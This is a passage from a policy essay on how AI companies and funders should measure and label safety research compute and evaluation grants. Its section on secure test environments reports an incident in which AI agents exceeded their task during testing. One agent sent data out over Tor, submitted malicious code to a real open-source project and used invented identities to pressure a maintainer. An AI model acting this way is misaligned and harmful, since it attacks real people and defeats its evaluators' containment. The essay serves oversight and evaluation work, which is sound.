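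Verifying chip use doesn't solve this. Gan notes that the spillover versions go wrong even though the regulator sees the allocation correctly. An auditor would have to check both how the company divides its computing power and whether the safety work advances capabilities.

Companies don't yet keep accounts that would allow the easier of those checks. Anthropic based its 6 per cent on best-effort labels for one week, and it said in the filing for its share sale that it plans and assesses computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". No outside agreement has required companies to keep such accounts either. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. As Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of computing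 power for safety research.

### What the report should state

The invented company could put everything a reader needs into one paragraph:

> From July to September, the company used 1,000 units of computing power for research. Safety research used 40 units, or 4 per cent. Dangerous-capability evaluation used another 20 units, or 2 per cent, half for elicitation and half for running finished tests. The safety share is between 4 and 6 per cent, depending on how readers class evaluation. By headcount it is between 6 and 10 per cent. In the previous quarter, under the same definitions, it was between 3.8 and 5.5 per cent of computing power.

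The definition needs an annex for doubtful cases, because companies will classify them differently. The annex should say how the company classifies copies of a model that it has trained not to refuse, tests of AI research ability, and general benchmarks that the evaluators use for forecasting. Readers will learn more from a few named projects in each category than from an abstract rule. A sentence such as "The scaffold for the network tests counts as elicitation, and the office agent built from it counts as product research" would be enough.

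The unit needs a time period, a total and conversion ratios between chips. Companies use several generations of chips from several makers, and an hour on the newest equals many hours on the oldest. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to include these ratios. Otherwise, a company that runs safety work mostly on old chips could raise its safety share by overrating those chips.

Ranges are unusual in corporate reports, and a communications department may resist one. But the range in the example comes from a disagreement about classification, and a company that reports only 6 takes a side without saying so. If the range is narrow, the company has shown that the dispute hardly matters in its case.

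The report should give amounts as well as shares, because computing power has been growing so fast that a share can fall while the work expands. By Gan's account, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. If a company's total computing grew fourfold while its safety computing doubled, the safety share would halve.

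Dean and Larsen would add a description of the method, a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. If the 6 per cent error that they think strong auditing could achieve is a share of all the computing power in the report, it could be as large as the invented company's whole safety line. The company should therefore estimate the error separately for the safety and evaluation lines.

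They also suggest that companies state outright that they aren't using undisclosed outside computing power or passing off capabilities work as something else. They expect this statement to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure it's true.

Outside labellers often have only a company's total figure for safety work. A researcher who reads "6 per cent" with no definition can ask the company whether that includes evaluation and, if it doesn't answer, publish the figure with the note "treatment of evaluation unknown". This is better than subtracting a guess for evaluation, because evaluation teams vary too much in size between companies for a standard correction to be reliable.

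### Errors that show in the figures

Some mistakes leave traces that a careful reader can find without access to the company.

Suppose the company renames its product-benchmarking group, which uses 30 units, "safety evaluation". Under the all-safety label, safety's share rises from 6 to 9 per cent and everything else falls from 940 units to 910. Moving 30 units from product research to new safety work would produce the same figures. With a separate line, the reader can see that the whole increase is in evaluation, which has grown from 20 units to 50, and can check whether the company is doing more dangerous-capability testing. If the company publishes no more dangerous-capability results than before, describes no new threat models and has changed no release decision, the increase most likely comes from the renaming.

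The OECD draft suggests that statisticians should be suspicious of a firm that reports a lot of R&D and very little other spending on innovation, because it may have put everything in one category. A similar check applies to AI companies, since they all benchmark their products. If a report shows a large safety evaluation team and almost no ordinary testing, the safety figure probably includes the ordinary testing.

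Double counting is visible when a report's categories add up to more than the company's total. If the invented company used 1,000 units but reports 60 for safety work, 20 for evaluation and 940 for everything else, the sum is 1,020 units, or 102 per cent, because it has counted the evaluation team's 20 units twice. The error is hidden if the company leaves out some categories or rescales the percentages to add up to 100, so the best protection is a complete table that includes the amounts.

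Anthropic's 6 per cent for safety and 12 per cent for AI-driven research are shares of the same total, but the categories may overlap, because an AI agent running a safety experiment might belong in both. Adding the two figures to get 18 per cent could therefore count some work twice. Job logs can help prevent this. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the record of each research job links to the jobs and agents it started, so an auditor can see that an elicitation experiment and the 50 agents it launched are one piece of work.

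If a company pays an outside group to test a model, both may list the work as their own. Anyone who adds up work across the field will then count it twice, and neither report alone will reveal the error. Under the OECD's rule for software, when one firm carries out an R&D project for another, the work belongs to the firm that performs it, and the buyer records a purchase. Evaluation could follow the same rule, with the outside group reporting the staff time and the company reporting outside evaluation as a separate expense. Chip time is harder to assign, because a tester who uses the company's interface runs the model on the company's machines. The simplest solution is for only the company to report it.

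A reorganisation can produce the largest jump in the safety share. Suppose the invented company's evaluation team was in the legal department, outside research, and the safety share was 40 units out of 980, or 4.1 per cent. The company then moves the team into its research division and calls its work safety. The share rises by almost half, to 60 out of 1,000, or 6 per cent, although everyone is doing the same work as before.

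In the published series this looks like a step, flat for several quarters, then a sudden rise, then flat again. Real growth is usually more gradual, although a large purchase of chips for safety work could also produce a step. The reorganisation shows in the total, because research as a whole grew by exactly the 20 units that the safety line gained.

Real changes and relabelling will often happen together. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, and a company that is reallocating its computing power will probably be reorganising its teams too. To separate the two effects, a company should also calculate the new quarter's figure under the old definition. Suppose it reports 6 per cent one quarter and 9 per cent the next, and the old definition would have given 7 per cent for the second quarter. One point of the increase is new safety work,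 and the other two come from the change of label. If the company no longer has the records for this calculation, it should start a new series and not join it to the old one.

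## Choosing a label for a grant

A funder has to label a project from its proposal alone, before anyone has built a scaffold or run a test, whereas a company can label its evaluation team by looking at last quarter's logs. The funder's label is therefore a forecast, and applicants seldom know who will want their code months later.

The funder can also change the work by attaching conditions to the money. For example, an applicant might request $1 million to write tasks about breaking into networks. Developers can train on the tasks if she publishes them with their solutions, but not if she keeps the solutions on her own machines. The effect test could therefore lead to opposite labels for the same researchers and tasks. A funder should label a proposal twice, once as submitted and once under the strictest conditions the applicant would accept.

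A funder could list this research on a separate line in its accounts, as a company could in its report, but it would still have to decide whether to fund the work.

### What funders ask about spillover

The best-documented example is a call for proposals on capability evaluations from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The call was open until April 2025 and offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. The grants were for benchmarks of dangerous abilities in AI agents, research on how to run and interpret evaluations, and ways to give outside evaluators access to models.

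Open Philanthropy required applicants to link each benchmark to a threat model. It preferred tests of a specific dangerous ability, such as hacking, to tests of general skills, such as coding. It also wanted grantees to keep some test questions private and to document the scaffold and prompts behind each score.

But its criteria for benchmarks didn't require every applicant to estimate capability spillover. On spillover, it only offered to fund guidance on publishing results responsibly, including how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into "optimization targets". Some of its other preferences could increase spillover. It favoured tasks that give partial credit and let an agent learn from feedback, which makes a test more informative but also more useful for reinforcement learning. It also suggested bounties for beating the scores that companies report, which would expose weak elicitation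 but also pay people to find better methods.

Government grants vary more. In November 2024, UK AISI announced a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds, the kind of work whose label is most doubtful. It has also offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on making society more resilient to AI, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects. UK AISI doesn't mention spillover in its short announcements of these programmes, so a labeller should check the full terms for it.

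The strictest rule is one the Center for AI Safety applies to its own research, not to grants. According to *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the group doesn't pursue research that "improves safety as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". A funder could easily adopt this rule. It would exclude a project to make models more truthful by making them more knowledgeable, but not a powerful hacking scaffold, because the scaffold improves safety through what people learn about the model. The rule doesn't limit a project's capabilities spillover.

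The Center for AI Safety's own publications show how much the rule allows. They include several general capability benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how well AI can automate remote work. These fit the rule because a benchmark doesn't make a model more capable by itself, though a developer could still use them as targets for improving models.

Funders could ask on the application form how much better the applicant's method is than the best one already public, and who will receive the applicant's tasks and code.

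### Four proposals

The proposals below are invented, along with their budgets and scores.

| Proposal | Request | What the applicant would release | Label as submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private biosecurity question set | $600,000 | Scores | Safety work |
| Public cyber scaffold | $900,000 | All the code | Capabilities work |
| Trial of how much a model helps novices | $2 million | Method and results | Safety work |
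| Public tracker of agent ability | $1.5 million | Monthly scores and a few sample tasks | Safety work, narrowly |

**The question set.** Virologists would write 400 questions about why an experiment had failed and how to rescue it, and would run the same questions on each new model. This is safety work because the ability the questions test is dangerous, developers have little commercial reason to measure it, and they would learn almost nothing from a score alone about how to raise it.

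Private questions can also be more realistic than public ones. The Center for AI Safety's WMDP benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The virologists could instead ask about the hazardous step itself. A leak would therefore be more serious, because the questions and answers together would be a troubleshooting manual. The label would change if the applicants sold the questions with their answers to a developer, or trained a model on them and let the trained model leave their control.

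The applicants want to build a scaffold for an agent that breaks into networks, and to publish it so that small evaluation groups can use it. In a pilot with 300 tasks, their scaffold solved 62 per cent and the best public one solved 50 per cent. Theirs also raised the model's score on 300 office tasks from 70 per cent to 80. Publishing it would immediately give criminals the 12-point improvement and every company that sells agents the 10-point improvement, so the project is capabilities work, however sincere the applicants are about helping evaluators.

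The project would become safety work if the applicants shared the code only with vetted evaluators and waited to publish it until a public scaffold did equally well. It would also have been safety work from the start if the pilot had shown no gain and the applicants only wanted to make the existing public scaffold easier to install.

In the proposed trial, volunteers with no laboratory training would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, half with a model and half with only the internet. The trial would have almost no spillover, so the label depends on the benefit.

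The benefit depends on the number of volunteers. Suppose 10 per cent would succeed with the internet alone, and the funder would worry if the model doubled that rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which takes about 325 people in each group. At $3,000 a person, that costs just under $2 million. If the funder offers $600,000, the applicants can afford 100 people in each group and have only about an even chance of detecting a doubling. A company could then cite "no significant effect" as a reason to drop a safeguard.

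A funder that can't pay for the full trial should decline it, or fund a study of a narrower question that 200 people can answer. It should also require the applicants to withhold the transcripts of volunteers who succeeded, since those would help anyone attempting the real procedure. A trial that finished after everyone had stopped using the model it tested would still be safety work by subject and purpose, but it would achieve very little.

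A proposed tracker website would report each month how long a task the leading AI agents can finish, including tasks in AI research. The applicants have no particular threat in mind, so Open Philanthropy's preference for specific dangers would count against the proposal. Customers and investors would be as interested in the site as regulators would be.

The case for calling the project safety work rests on Christiano's argument that governments learn more from public measurements than developers do. Some proposed rules for slowing AI development would also need such measurements. This is the least secure of the four labels. If the applicants released all their tasks with automatic scoring, developers could train on them, and the project would look more like capabilities work. If no government or company has used the measurements in a decision within two years, the funder should reclassify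 the project from safety to general benchmarking.

### Writing the conditions

Staged publication means releasing results in steps. A grantee might give the full results to the developer and a government institute first, publish the scores a month later, and publish the method only when it no longer gives anyone a new ability. A fixed date for publishing the method is easy to enforce but may come too early. A trigger, such as a public scaffold scoring within three points of the grantee's, follows the spillover more closely but requires repeated comparisons. The funder could set a trigger and pay for a check every six months.

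The funder should also say who can read the unpublished method, so that someone outside the project can check it for errors.

Restricted access keeps tasks and scaffolds with named people who need them. It depends on the grantee's security, which small research groups often neglect. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for running public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A new group of three virologists would probably be an easier target. A funder that requires them to keep 400 dangerous questions secret should add money for security, and should visit to check it before they write the questions.

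A ban on selling tasks to developers as training material should also cover licences and gifts, and should bind whoever owns the tasks after the grant ends. The FrontierMath case shows why ownership matters. The funder could make a university or government institute a co-owner and require its consent for any transfer. Developers could still pay the grantee to run the test, as long as they received only the score.

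Selling tasks may be the grantee's easiest way to survive without grants, so a funder that bans it can expect to be asked for more money later.

### Secure test environments

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what can go wrong even at a well-resourced evaluator. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

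AISI tested seven models in two simulated networks, over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond their task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. At that rate, a grantee who ran the test a dozen times with Mythos 5 would have about a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one such action. However, most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and the rate could be very different on another task.

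No agent escaped from its test machine. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off so that the test would show the models' full ability. AISI had judged this acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. The alert came three days after the actions began on 25 July because AISI had only general security monitoring and didn't monitor the test as it ran. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

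The changes that AISI made before resuming most of its evaluations could each become a grant condition:

- Internet access needs a specific justification. The default is an isolated network with copies of the software an attacker would download.
- Monitoring runs during the test and can stop an agent that goes beyond its task.
- Evaluators assume when designing a test that the model may break its limits. They also check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

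The first condition isn't enough if the grantee only believes that the network is closed. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for leading developers, describes test environments with unintended internet access, which some models used to attack real systems. A funder should ask for proof that someone tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment and failed.

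Instructions to the agent are also a weak safeguard. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using short-lived passwords and keys that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, adds steps to take after an incident, such as keeping evidence, strengthening containment before restarting, and telling the government and anyone affected. These practices are voluntary, but a funder can make them binding by writing them into the grant contract.

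Secure testing might cost the invented scaffold project a large part of its $900,000, and a small group might still do it badly. Funding one secure facility for several grantees to share would probably be cheaper. There may be room for such projects. In *Evals projects I'd like to see*, a staff member promoting Open Philanthropy's call was most excited about work on outside access and security, and wrote that the call had attracted many strong benchmark proposals.

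### Whether companies would pay anyway

The main argument for outside funding is that a company has a reason to write tests its models will pass, because a model that seems harmless needs fewer safeguards and reaches customers sooner. Open Philanthropy noted in its call that developers have incentives to downplay risks. Even without cheating, a company can stop improving a scaffold while the score is still below the threshold, and nobody outside will know what another month of work would have found.

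There is little public evidence that companies do this deliberately, and OpenAI's decision about Astra went against its commercial interest. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a model looks safe because it is harmless or because the test was weak, so the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring.

The main objection is that a grant may pay for work companies would do themselves. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore companies' plans may waste money on duplication. They name three areas likely to progress slowly without outside support, and evaluation isn't one of them. Companies sometimes also pay outsiders to do this work. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* announced funding for other organisations to build tests of advanced capabilities.

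Duplication affects a grant's value more than it affects the label. If a company would certainly have written an identical test, the grant adds no benefit and no spillover, so the funder has wasted its money. The label changes only if the funded test would differ from the company's in quality or in who receives the results.

Suppose an independent test would prevent 10 units of harm, and a company has a 70 per cent chance of writing its own if the funder doesn't pay for one. If the company's test would be just as good, the expected benefit without the grant is 7 units, so the grant adds 3. If the company's test would be easier to pass and prevent only 4 units, the expected benefit without the grant is 2.8, so the grant adds 7.2. The funder should therefore put as much effort into finding out how good the company's test would be as into finding out whether the company would write one.

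On that reasoning, the question set and the trial are the best candidates for outside money. Both could produce results a company wouldn't welcome, and the trial is too slow and expensive for most product schedules. The scaffold is the worst candidate, because developers already spend heavily on agents. Grants can also fund tests that governments use. Open Philanthropy noted that British and American government testers had used benchmarks funded through its 2023 call to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

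Funding alone doesn't give an evaluator access to a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that UK AISI wouldn't get access to the two companies' new models. The institute has no legal power to compel access, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. A private grantee has even less leverage. If a proposal depends on testing models before release, the funder should hold back most of the money until the applicant has a written agreement with a developer.

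Even that may come too late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Evaluators who work inside the company may find it harder to stay independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

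Outside funding helps most with that last group of conditions. A developer can give evaluators access to its models, but if it also pays their salaries, readers will wonder whether they held back. A grant for those salaries would count as safety work under all three tests if the evaluators can publish findings the developer dislikes and don't help its engineers build on their elicitation methods.
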